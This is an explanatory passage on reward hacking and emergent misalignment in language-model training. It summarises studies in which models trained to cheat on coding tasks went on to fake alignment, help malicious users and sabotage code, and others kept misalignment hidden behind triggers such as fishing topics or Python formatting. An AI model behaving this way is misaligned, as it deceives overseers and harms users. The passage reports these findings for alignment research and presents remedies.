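The effects of a flawed reward may also extend well beyond the tasks that contain the flaw. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic took a language model that had learned only to predict text and described ways to cheat on programming tasks to it, through invented documents or its prompt. They then trained it on environments from Anthropic's production training in which those cheats worked.

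The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims and tried to sabotage code, none of which its reward had encouraged. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces other, often worse kinds.

Preventing the model from cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour. Designers therefore have a stronger reason to make a penalty effective early in training, since the result may otherwise be worse than a few dishonest solutions. Blind spots in a detector also matter more, because a model that switches to undetected cheats is still learning to cheat and might develop the wider misbehaviour too. The study did not test that case directly.

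Ordinary safety training after the cheating only partly helped. When the training used prompts that resembled chat conversations, the model behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training worked better.

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, leaves the reward unchanged but tells the model in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable on the task. The model still learns to cheat, but because it has permission, it doesn't learn from this to act against its instructions more generally. The method greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests, though designers still have to deal with the cheating itself.

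### Misbehaviour behind a trigger

A model that passes standard tests after a remedy for bad training may still misbehave in situations that resemble that training. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues showed this in *Conditional misalignment* (April 2026) for three remedies: mixing bad training examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting. They used supervised fine-tuning, so their results are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

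To test the first remedy, the researchers trained OpenAI models on recipes. Every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, and all the others were safe. After training on a mixture with 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. When the researchers changed the questions to mention the sea or fishing, misaligned answers appeared. The rate was 4.3% for a question about making money quickly in the maritime industry and 8.7% for a remark about being bored on a fishing trip.

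They found larger effects when they mixed ordinary chat answers with programs that contained security flaws. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to general questions unrelated to programming. In the last column, the only change was an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

| Model | Insecure programs in training | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
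| GPT-4o | 20% | at most 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | at most 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | at most 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | at most 2.1% | 43.3% |

The standard test gave nearly the same results for a model trained on a small share of bad data as for one trained almost entirely on bad data. Even when only 5% of the training data was insecure code, the model showed some misalignment when given the Python prompt.

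The models resemble the policy in the ten-environment example that drops a trait only where the trait lowers its reward. Good examples taught them how to behave in ordinary conversation, but the bad examples still determined how they responded to prompts that looked like programming. A model that had learned from insecure programs could still misbehave on such prompts after training on 10,000 good chat examples.

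Inoculation prompting also left triggers that could make a model misbehave. These were the inoculating instruction itself, harmless instructions in a similar form, and instructions with the opposite meaning. Models misbehaved less often when the training answers came from the model itself or included its reasoning. Reinforcement learning usually has both features, so the problem may be milder there, but neither feature eliminated it. Dubiński and colleagues still consider the remedies worth using, because they often eliminated misbehaviour under ordinary prompts and reduced it even when a trigger was present.

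If training penalised file deletion only in terminal tasks, the designer should also test whether the agent deletes files through a web page or a spreadsheet program. And if every penalised task opened with the same instructions, the designer should test the agent without them.

### Teaching behaviour that carries over

Training on situations that resemble a test can make the test less informative. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models on cases like those in a test of fictional ethical dilemmas. The models did better on that test but no better on separate audits of their behaviour.

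Less direct training carried over better to new situations. When the researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from being tempted to misbehave. Training on documents that explained how Claude should act and why also helped. The researchers varied the training data, not the penalty weights, so their results don't show how large a penalty should be. But they do suggest that a model may need more than a list of penalised cases to behave well in new ones.

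Good behaviour that is rewarded directly can also carry over to situations outside training, though more in some models than in others. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction in realistic scenarios. They trained the open model GPT-OSS-20B for 100 updates, with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts per update. The model improved in subjects outside its training and on general alignment tests, and became harder to corrupt with prompts that asked it to play a bad character. Two other models gained much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic training data was not good enough to improve those models, and that newer models had less room for improvement.
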